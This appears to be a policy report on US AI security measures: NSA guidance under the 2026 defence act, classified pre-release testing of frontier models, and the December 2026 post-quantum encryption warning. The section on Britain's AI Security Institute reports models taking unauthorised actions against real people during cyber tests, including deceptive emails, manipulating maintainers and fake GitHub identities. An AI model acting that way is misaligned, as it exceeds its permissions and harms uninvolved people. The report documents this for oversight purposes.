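Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young sponsored the Senate version, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. Their *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, introduced in November, replaced "playbook" with "guidance" and dropped the hypothetical government project. It expanded the focus from theft to include sabotage, and called for specific advice on model weights, staff vetting, network access and counterintelligence.

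The two bills also split public and secret material differently. The House sponsors wanted "general guidelines" in the public part and allowed "detailed methodologies" in the annex. The senators wanted to publish "detailed best practices", with an optional annex and some secret material for briefing "service providers", a term they did not define. A company without security clearance would have done much better under the Senate bill, since the House bill might have given it little more than the NSA's April 2024 sheet already did.

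Congress adopted neither arrangement. The text that became law on 18 December 2025 is a short section in the intelligence authorisation division of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

| | House bill | Senate bill | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and other well-resourced groups | States and other well-resourced groups | States |
| Technology | Advanced AI whose theft would pose a "grave national security threat" | Same test | "Artificial intelligence technologies", with no definition |
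| Public part | General guidelines | Detailed best practices | Optional |
| Secret part | Optional annex | Optional annex, plus briefing material | Optional |
| Final report to Congress | Within 270 days | Within 365 days | None |
| Clause against use as regulation | Yes, but narrow | No | No |

### What the law requires

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA's director to identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, especially those specific to protecting it from theft or sabotage by states. The director must also identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would help an adversary, and find strategies to "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover". Those five verbs match the five headings of the original version of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so the outline of the guidance is public even though the guidance itself may be secret.

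The new section amends *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, which gave the AI centre a legal basis a year earlier. Under the older text, the centre had to promote safe use of AI among defence suppliers and the managers of National Security Systems. The amendment also lets the director share guidance with research bodies and private companies, so a laboratory with no military contracts could now receive it.

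The director "shall publish" the guidance and share it with whichever of these organisations the director considers appropriate, "at unclassified or classified levels". Despite the word "publish", this seems to allow the director to keep the whole document secret and share it with only a few companies. The law does not require a public text with a secret annex, though that remains plausible because both bills proposed one.

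A company cannot tell from the law whether its models count as "advanced". The bills would also have left the director to decide, but they gave a test and examples, such as AI that matches human experts in offensive hacking or research. The vagueness does little harm while the guidance is voluntary, but it would cause more trouble if the guidance became binding.

The law omits a House bill clause that barred anyone from treating the list of security levels that needed government involvement as authority for regulation or enforcement. That clause did not cover the rest of the playbook. Its omission does not give the NSA power to regulate, because section 6601 only directs the agency to write guidance and work with outsiders "on a voluntary basis". A later law or a contract could still require companies to follow the guidance. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber,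 intelligence matters* (2025) reported that the same defence act separately requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for certain AI technologies.

The lack of a deadline may matter more. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* sets dates for reports on subjects from border drones to secure telephones but does not mention section 6601. In it, the House and Senate committees also complain that officials never set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine, which the previous year's act required, and did not respond to repeated inquiries about it. Since officials neglected that explicit requirement, they could easily postpone one that has no deadline.

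Under section 6504, the director can close the centre from late December 2027, after giving Congress six months' notice and an explanation.

### Whether the guidance exists

Under the House timetable, the NSA would have had to give Congress a final report by 14 September 2026, while the Senate timetable would have run until 18 December. The NSA has issued several papers on related subjects, but none appears to be the guidance that Congress ordered.

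A March 2026 paper on the AI supply chain is the closest in subject. According to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, it covers weaknesses in training data, models, software, hardware and outside services. These topics overlap with one of the three elements in section 6601.

Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, in their September warning about distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. They recommended improving detection, changing the answers that suspicious users receive, and sharing intelligence between companies, but these measures would not stop someone from copying a model's weights.

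The October practices on control incidents, from NIST, NSA and CISA, have a different purpose. They exclude anything an agent does on the instructions of "any adversarial source", so they do not cover an agent that a foreign spy has taken over.

The NSA's list of AI announcements, *News & Highlights*, did not include a playbook in July 2026. It did not include the March paper either, so the playbook's absence from the list proves little. The NSA could also have already given companies secret guidance. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agency has done nothing or has complied in secret. The agency could settle the question without endangering a source by confirming that the guidance exists and giving its date.

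### Who could read an annex

The intelligence act also has a classified annex, which contains the schedule of what each intelligence programme may spend. The committees explain that this schedule "has the status of law". This works because the agencies that must obey the schedule already have cleared staff and secure rooms, and the committees that wrote it can check what the agencies do.

An AI company that wanted to keep and use an annex on model security would normally have to go through several steps:

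1. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance sponsors the company, which cannot apply on its own.
2. Officials examine the company's ownership for foreign influence and investigate its senior managers.
3. Investigators clear each employee who needs to read the annex.
4. The company prepares a room that meets the rules for the material's classification, and the employees read it there.

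A company without cleared staff or a secure room would have to rely on a cleared consultant or on its cloud provider, which might have people who could read the annex and adjust the service. The government has used such intermediaries before. Under its Enhanced Cybersecurity Services programme, the Department of Homeland Security gave classified signs of attack to cleared internet companies, which used them to filter their customers' traffic without showing the customers the classified information. The Senate bill's briefings for "service providers" might have worked similarly.

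If a company has a security chief with a clearance but no room for reading classified material, the chief could read the annex at a government office. Suppose the annex names a make of network switch that a foreign service can break into, while the public part only advises companies to review their network equipment. The chief can order a replacement but, like the chief executives briefed in 2010, cannot tell uncleared engineers why.

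Replacing the switch could also reveal the secret. Suppose five laboratories use it, and each ordinarily has a 5% chance of replacing it in any given quarter. If their decisions were independent, the chance of all five replacing it in a given quarter would be about 1 in 3 million. A foreign service that lost access to all five at once would probably guess why. The laboratories could spread the replacements over a year to make them look routine, but the last laboratory would then stay exposed for most of that year.

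An annex would therefore work better for some secrets than for others. With a list of the traces a particular intruder leaves, a cleared analyst can search the company's records without changing anything the intruder can see. But if the analyst finds the intruder, the company has to act, and more people will need an explanation.

### How an auditor could check compliance

An auditor without a clearance could check only the public part. In the example, a laboratory could pass that audit while every message on its internal network went through the compromised switch. A cleared auditor could check both parts but could tell customers little more than whether the company passed, leaving them in the same position as buyers of TEMPEST equipment. Section 6601 does not provide for any audits.

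The NSA could make the secret measure easier to check by turning it into a public one, such as a list of approved switches that leaves out the unsafe model along with several others. Any auditor could then compare the company's equipment with the list. But buyers would have to trust the agency's choices, and after Dual EC some would wonder whether the agency had approved a product because it could break into it.

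A cleared team could instead attack the laboratory with the methods in the annex and publish only whether it got in. This tests the defences themselves, and the company can spend its money on whatever works. A few failed attacks would be weak evidence that the laboratory is secure, though. If each independent attempt had a one in five chance of success, ten attempts would all fail about 11% of the time.

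### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump gave the government another way to work with AI companies on 5 June 2026, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum is mostly about military and intelligence agencies' own use of AI, but one paragraph concerns the security of the companies that make it. It gave the secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies, with the NSA working through its AI centre.

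The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, better protection for data centres and help with vetting staff. They may also include security research that companies "cannot undertake alone" and technical support like that given to defence suppliers. This matches several of the needs that RAND and the SL5 task force identified. For example, a laboratory that joined might learn whether its encrypted link between two cities was safe before general guidance appeared. The FBI's director is an addressee, but the public text gives the bureau no task in these partnerships.

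The White House also promised a classified annex to the memorandum within 90 days, by 3 September, to cover "sensitive national security issues". This is separate from any annex to the guidance under section 6601. The memorandum's annex may contain further instructions about AI companies, or it may cover only weapons and intelligence work.

Two other tasks resemble the missing playbook more closely. Officials had 120 days to draft baseline AI security practices for the military and intelligence agencies and to submit standard methods for testing AI, including ways to check that "high-security AI systems" conform to the rules. The testing methods may be classified. Both the practices and the methods apply to the government, and a private laboratory would have to follow them only if a contract or another rule required it.

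The partnership paragraph has the same weakness as the law. A company that finds the advice too expensive to follow can decline to take part. The memorandum also does not require officials to publish a list of partners or report how much the partners' security has improved.

### The case for compulsion

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on 30 November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the security of leading AI laboratories should be a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gave an economic reason for this the year before, when it told the government that the industry spends too little on defence against states, which it called "a clear market failure" (IFP 2025).

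Some invented figures show how such a failure could arise. Suppose a protective measure costs $200 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the measure saves the company an expected $100 million a year, so the company will not pay for it. But if the theft would also do $10 billion of damage to everyone else, the measure saves the country an expected $1.1 billion a year, and requiring it by law would be well worth the $200 million.

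The answer depends heavily on the second figure, which nobody outside government can estimate with much confidence. A stolen model might help a foreign army for years, or it might be out of date in months. Intelligence agencies may know more about what foreign states would do with it, and that secret knowledge could affect the choice of policy even if it didn't change which security measures engineers should take.

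Others argue that companies lack the means as well as the incentive. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* contends that companies "cannot secure these critical assets alone", and its main concern is models that laboratories use internally before release. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists access to classified intelligence and secure computing among the things that government has and no company can replicate. These arguments support government help, but they support compulsion only if companies would refuse that help, and voluntary partnerships are an easier way to find out whether they would.

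Competition gives companies a reason to refuse voluntary security measures, since a laboratory that isolates its weights may fall behind rivals that do not. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an August 2026 essay about the automation of AI research, proposes that AI rules should avoid "systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs". That principle also counts against leaving security voluntary. Requiring the same measures of every laboratory would remove the disadvantage within the United States, but not against foreign competitors.

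### Objections to compulsion

The same essay sets two tests for rules: they should cost little even if the feared risks prove unlikely, and they should avoid "concentrating power in a small set of companies". Secure rooms, cleared staff and inspections would probably fail both tests, because much of their cost does not depend on a company's size. If they cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.5% of a $10 billion annual budget but a quarter of a $200 million one. Congress could limit the requirements to models whose theft would do grave harm, as both 2025 bills would have done for the guidance. It could also pay part of the cost, and a small company with a very capable model would need that money most.

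An incident in June 2026 shows how disruptive a sudden security order can be. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic found it too hard to block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. They were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

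The department was worried about a way around the models' safety limits, and a planned security rule would allow more time to prepare. Even so, the affair shows how much a leading laboratory depends on foreign staff. A classified annex would separate those staff from their colleagues in a different way. Model weights are not normally classified, so a foreign researcher could keep training a model but could not be told why the company had changed the network around it. If that researcher managed the network, the company would have to find someone else to make the change.

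Secrecy also makes it hard to know which rules apply to which companies. According to TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the White House drew up a separate framework for frontier models in 2026 and shared it only with participating companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could read it. By December, VandeHei (2026) was comparing the government's private dealings with the laboratories to "a secret regulatory regime" in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. This secrecy puts start-ups at a disadvantage because they cannot prepare for rules that only their largest competitors have read.

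A November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would avoid part of this problem. Defence and intelligence agencies would join NIST and others in setting hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and would publish the levels within six months. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks. If some examiners had security clearances, they could use classified information to decide where to look, while companies would be held only to rules they could read. The agencies would still have to agree to publish the measures themselves.

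Congress has made little progress towards binding requirements. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and on 29 September AI executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By then, Josh Gottheimer, one of the four sponsors of the original playbook bill, had introduced another bill that would require the NSA to examine the most powerful models before their release.

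## NSA testing of unreleased AI models

Gottheimer's bill would make compulsory what the US government has so far arranged by agreement. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme under which companies give officials early access to their most capable models, and the NSA uses a secret test to decide which models qualify. Testing is another way for secret knowledge to affect AI security, because the agency can try an attack method on a model and pass on only the result, without writing the method down.

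### What the order set up

The programme's legal basis is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of how good AI models are at hacking. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. Officials consult NIST on the programme's design, but NIST is not listed among those consulted on this decision.

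The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will use it early to strengthen their defences. Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners. This may be earlier than the public release, which news reports usually describe as the end of the period.

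An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing in May. The shorter period leaves testers less time, but David Sacks, a White House adviser, welcomed it because laboratories could comply without delaying their releases.

Developers cannot opt out of the first step. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," wrote Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank. The order rules out using the programme as a licensing scheme, but it leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government issued the export order against Anthropic, which a company would probably consider when deciding whether to volunteer its next model.

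### NIST's centre and the NSA

Before June, most of the government's known testing of unreleased models took place at NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI. The centre had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the agreements also allow classified testing.

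Insurance Journal (2026) reported that developers often give the centre versions of their models with weaker safety guardrails. Testers can use these versions to see what a model can do without its refusals, which is also what someone who stole the weights could get it to do.

The centre soon became much less visible. Gold reports in CNN's *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had the centre delete its May announcement within days because it would conflict with the planned order. The centre also had to stop communicating with the public and attending meetings with other agencies. This account relies largely on unnamed sources. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about press reports that the centre could no longer publish its test results. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), he supports a role for the NSA but asks officials to keep publishing where possible, because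 other researchers and developers learn from the results.

Officials disagree about who should do the testing. Gold's unnamed sources said some favour the NSA, while others think CAISI is the only agency with the right staff and worry that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. VandeHei wrote in December that only the NSA has the skills and people to attack leading models in tests. Both views could be partly right, because CAISI's strength is evaluating AI and the NSA's is breaking into computer systems. CAISI has about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year.

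At an intelligence conference in August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that Kosiba did not name any companies or confirm that one had supplied an unreleased model. His remarks also did not show that the programme was fully running.

"Access" can mean that the NSA uses a model through the company's own service, runs a copy inside a government system, or receives it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba was also talking about the agency's own use of AI. According to Defense One, current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was using a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks. They said it was also assessing how well Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

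The NSA therefore has a conflict of interest much like the one it has over software flaws. It decides whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, but it also has its own uses for such a model and might prefer that only a few trusted users, including itself, have access. No public evidence shows that this conflict has influenced a decision, but such evidence would be hard to find because the benchmark is secret.

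### The rules agreed in private

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said that the framework was finished, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The official still defended keeping the framework private, saying that its unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

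The next day, officials reviewed the text with staff from Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to unnamed sources in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) also cites unnamed sources, three in all, for the plan to share the details only with participating companies.

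Some of the contents leaked within hours. People briefed on the meetings, again unnamed, described these provisions in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term.
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access.
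- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

The leaked wording does not make clear whose employees the limits cover. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets them as covering the developer's own staff. That would stop a company from freely using its new model in-house during the review, which goes well beyond anything in the published order. But the limits may apply mainly to officials, because the order calls for protection against leaks and insiders while the government has the model.

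It is also uncertain how firm the arrangement is. Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to it, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, called the subject of the talks "secret safety measures". The leaked measures are in substance largely public already, since isolated storage, logging and restricted access all appear in the agencies' deployment sheet of April 2024. The full text may specify how strict these measures should be, which the sheet does not.

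Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were the wrong way to regulate such an important technology. A column in Semafor expressed less alarm, arguing that officials did not yet have much to hide, a view consistent with the undefined terms.

### Mythos and the classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a public claim about a classified AI test on 11 June, while arguing for compulsory testing at the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) hearing. He said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed the claim to Gen. Rudd, the NSA's director.

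The remark was second-hand, and "our" could mean the whole government's systems, not just the NSA's. The four witnesses came from a trade association, two think tanks and a research institute, so nobody from the NSA was on the panel to confirm or correct it.

Later in June, an unnamed US official gave a more modest account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that it had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

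By then many people on social media were citing Warner's remark, which The Economist had quoted, as news that an AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said that it would be a mistake to take the words literally and that the article should have included caveats. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* recounts the correction. Joshi thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under particular conditions. That is a reasonable guess, but he did not claim to have seen the test.

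A test probably took place, and Mythos probably found real flaws quickly. Judging the result also requires knowing how many systems it attacked, what help people gave it and where it started. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a model that starts inside one with a working account has avoided much of the difficulty of breaking in. Finding a flaw in one layer of defence falls far short of getting through all of them.

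More than 100 security experts and executives told the government in June that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the export restrictions lifted, which gave them a reason to play down the danger. But if they were right, the test may have shown more about how secure the classified systems were than about Mythos.

### What a secret test can do

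Suppose the NSA knows of 40 unrepaired flaws in widely used software. It gives the software to a new model and counts how many of them the model finds. If the model finds 30, other people with access to it could probably find most flaws of that kind, and officials have a good reason to ask for a delay in its release while manufacturers repair the flaws. A standards committee could not publish this test without revealing the 40 flaws. The NSA can run it and tell the developer only that the model is above the threshold.

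The agency can do the same with secret targets, for instance by testing a model against a copy of a weapons network. It can also check whether a model knows classified information. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only the government can measure this adequately. An examiner who did not know the secret would not recognise it in the model's answer. Keeping the questions secret also prevents developers from training a model to pass.

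Keeping the 40 flaws secret depends on where the test runs. If the NSA sends its questions through the developer's service, the developer's logs may record details of the flaws. The agency can avoid this by running a copy of the model on its own machines, but that creates another set of weights that a foreign intelligence service could steal, and the developer has to trust the government to guard it.

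Verdicts can also reveal the threshold. Suppose a developer has a private test that ranks models in the same order as the NSA's. If it submits a version that scores in the middle of the possible range, the verdict rules out half of that range. Six such verdicts would narrow the range to one sixty-fourth of its original size, and the developer could then train its next model to score just below the threshold. Officials have reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which would leave little opportunity for such experiments.

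The benchmark measures how well a model attacks other systems, not how well the developer protects the model's weights. A verdict could still help the developer's security staff argue for a larger budget, because foreign services have more reason to steal a model that is very good at hacking. The staff would not learn which service might try to steal it, or whether their encryption devices would stop the theft.

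### What developers and the public lose

A developer cannot read the criteria while training a model. The order lets officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so a company might learn its result but not the reason. If the NSA labelled a model dangerous because someone had set up the test wrongly, the company would have little information it could use to point out the mistake.

A company that disputed its classified score would also have no obvious place to complain. The order provides no appeal and states that it creates no rights a company could enforce in court. That statement is standard in executive orders and does not prevent a challenge under other laws. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and a federal court removed the label, though Gold notes that a related case was still pending. Contesting a classified score would be harder because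 the company would first need to see the evidence.

Because the NSA's benchmark results are secret, they also can't help buyers, such as a hospital choosing between two American models. CAISI's published evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, described its models' security weaknesses and compared the models with American ones.

Smaller developers are at the greatest disadvantage. Axios's sources say many of them will probably fall outside the framework because their models are less advanced. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports an industry worry that others may stay out because they know too little about it. Companies that release open models avoid the review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. None of these companies can use the NSA's criteria to test their own models.

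Representative Lori Trahan wants to put the oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", and is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would do so. A civilian agency could publish its procedures and hear appeals, but it would still need the NSA for any test based on secret flaws.

### How Britain does it

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of DSIT, the ministry that wrote the British code of practice. It has tested models since 2023 and has about three times as many staff as CAISI. In 2024 it released Inspect, its testing software, so that anyone can set up and repeat similar tests. Outsiders can examine much of how the institute works, though it does not publish everything.

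It has also disclosed a failure of its own. Nolan reports that during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. They sent deceptive emails, tried to manipulate the maintainers of real software and created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

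The institute disclosed that it had given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters. It said it did not fully understand why the models had moved on to real targets. It also said it was building network controls and live monitoring. A small company that tests its own models can act on that information immediately.

The figures are less useful for comparing the two models, because readers would need to know how many times the institute ran each one. The 19 actions also came from a few connected behaviours, so they were not 19 separate failures.

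The institute's openness does not give it power over American companies. The June export directive cut it off from Mythos, though by July it was testing Mythos 5. Like the NSA, it also cannot publish a test that relies on a secret flaw. But once manufacturers have repaired the flaw and customers have installed the update, the NSA could publish the old test question and the models' scores on it, as long as that did not reveal a source. Outsiders could then check at least some of the NSA's past verdicts.

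### Reports of models held back

VandeHei's article of 6 December suggests that the verdicts may carry more weight than the word "voluntary" implies. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". The article cites no source for this, named or unnamed, and does not identify the models. It attributes the rejections to the administration as a whole, not to the NSA. The comparison with "a secret regulatory regime" is VandeHei's own, and VandeHei broadly approves of the government's approach.

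Some of these cases may already be public, such as the export order against Anthropic. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its most advanced model to partners officials approved. Both companies objected and later released their models widely. If there are other cases, outsiders cannot tell whether the classified benchmark played any part in them.

Trump's executive order gives nobody the power to reject a model. Officials who wanted to stop a release would have to use another law, such as export controls, or rely on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government. A request might well persuade a company that sells to the government or fears another export order. According to VandeHei, officials have also asked laboratories to pause some research that could help break encryption, and it is unclear whether all the laboratories complied.

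## The encryption warning of December 2026

The encryption research that officials reportedly asked AI laboratories to pause became publicly known on 2 December 2026. That day the NSA told operators of National Security Systems to speed up their move to new encryption, partly because AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. The agency did not name the companies or the encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves three days later.

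Although AI prompted it, this advice is about the encryption that protects nearly everything on the internet, not about securing AI systems. Unusually, the companies knew the secret first and told the NSA.

### What public-key encryption protects

Before two computers can exchange encrypted messages, they need a shared secret key. Public-key encryption lets them agree on one over a line that anybody may be listening to. A common method uses elliptic curves, the same kind of mathematics as Dual EC. Both computers start from a published point *P*:

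1. One computer picks a secret number *a* and sends the point *aP*.
2. The other picks a secret number *b* and sends *bP*.
3. Each multiplies the point it received by its own secret number. Both get *abP*, which gives them the shared key.

If *P* were the ordinary number 7, *a* were 3 and *b* were 5, the computers would send 21 and 35, and both would arrive at 105. On the curves in common use, nobody has published a practical way to undo the multiplication and find *a* or *b*. RSA, an older system, relies instead on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product.

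Digital signatures use the same mathematics. They let websites prove their identity and PC makers sign firmware updates. An attacker who could work out private keys from public ones could read other people's traffic and send fake updates that computers would accept.

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one, but a spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later if one is built. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes the remedy as a family of algorithms designed to withstand attacks from such machines. These algorithms run on ordinary computers.

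### The replacements and their deadlines

NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, after a multi-year public contest. ML-KEM sets up shared keys and ML-DSA makes signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy in two dimensions, but no one has shown a practical way to do it in hundreds.

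The NSA drew CNSA 2.0, its list of algorithms for National Security Systems, from these public standards. The slides of an NSA talk by Stern (2026) match each general-purpose algorithm on the list to a NIST publication. CISA, NIST and the NSA had also made the basic advice public before NIST finished the standards, urging organisations to inventory their encryption and plan the change.

Most of the deadlines also predate the warning:

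| Who | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for National Security Systems | New purchases | 1 January 2027 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Key exchange in the most important systems | 2030 |
| British organisations | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Signatures in the most important systems | 2031 |
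| US federal agencies | Everything else | 2035 |

Only the two AI laboratories set their date in December. The federal dates come from Executive Order 14412 of June 2026, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report them in *Feds*. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, instead describes the order as moving the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin's account is more detailed, and it would explain Otto's if Otto meant the most important systems.

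### Seven days of announcements

People were nervous before the NSA wrote anything, because rumours had spread that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Anthropic added to the unease on Monday 30 November by announcing that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

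The NSA published its press release and a technical advisory on Wednesday 2 December. It wrote that AI companies' discoveries, together with the existing worry about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

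Britain's NCSC used the word "urgent" in the headline of its response but pointed organisations to its existing timetable. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, recommended "a measured approach" for most users. That night eight companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) backed the American call. Their full statement, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), is two sentences long and gives no reason for the hurry.

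On Thursday the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

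Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement on Saturday 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed", so no software patch can remove them and users have to change algorithms. The companies also said that NIST's new standards do not share the weaknesses and that the public faces no immediate threat.

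*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratories will not publish their methods. They are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). By then officials were trying to calm people down, and one told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that "the world is not ending" (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

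### What the advisory asks for

The technical advisory sets out six steps, which R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) goes through. Operators should:

1. list where they use public-key encryption, and which algorithms;
2. configure TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, to refuse weaker options;
3. set up new certificate authorities, the systems that vouch for other computers' keys;
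4. issue new certificates and sign software again;
5. update firmware;
6. decide what to do about equipment that they cannot fix, and watch it closely.

In the press release the NSA also tells buyers to write CNSA 2.0 into contracts and to choose equipment with enough memory and processing power to run new algorithms later. The agency gives priority to firmware signatures, because some devices check them with a key and an algorithm that the owner cannot change. A buyer who chooses such a device with the wrong algorithm may have to replace the hardware.

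Mark Dalton of R Street, a Washington think tank, found the headline hard to reconcile with the steps. Operators can change some settings at once, but most of the steps belong to a modernisation plan that will take months or years. The steps also depend on one another, since an organisation needs a certificate authority before it can issue new certificates. Dalton warned that reading "immediately" as an order to finish at once could cause outages. Supply is also short, as only 16 post-quantum products had the FIPS 140-3 certification required by federal buyers as of September.

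Signatures will probably take longest to replace. Once both ends of a connection use ML-KEM, it protects their new traffic. With signatures, adding a new certificate authority does not help while computers still trust the old one, because an attacker who can forge the old authority's certificates can still fool those computers. Hurst (2026) makes this point in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drawing on experience of such changes, and recalls DNSSEC, a system for signing the internet's address records. The White House told federal agencies to adopt DNSSEC by December 2009, but NIST can still find federal domains without signatures.

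Hurst thinks that record is enough to explain the NSA's tone. An engineer can show a public advisory to a reluctant purchasing department, and every supplier gets the same message on the same day.

### Two tones and no named algorithm

There can be a "significant threat" without an "immediate and widespread threat." A threat can be significant because it will arrive while the secrets it exposes still matter, or immediate for a few targets without being widespread. The NSA wrote its advisory for people who run military and intelligence systems, some of which stay in use for decades, while the joint statement addressed the whole country. But readers saw the two texts together, both carried the NSA's name, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief.

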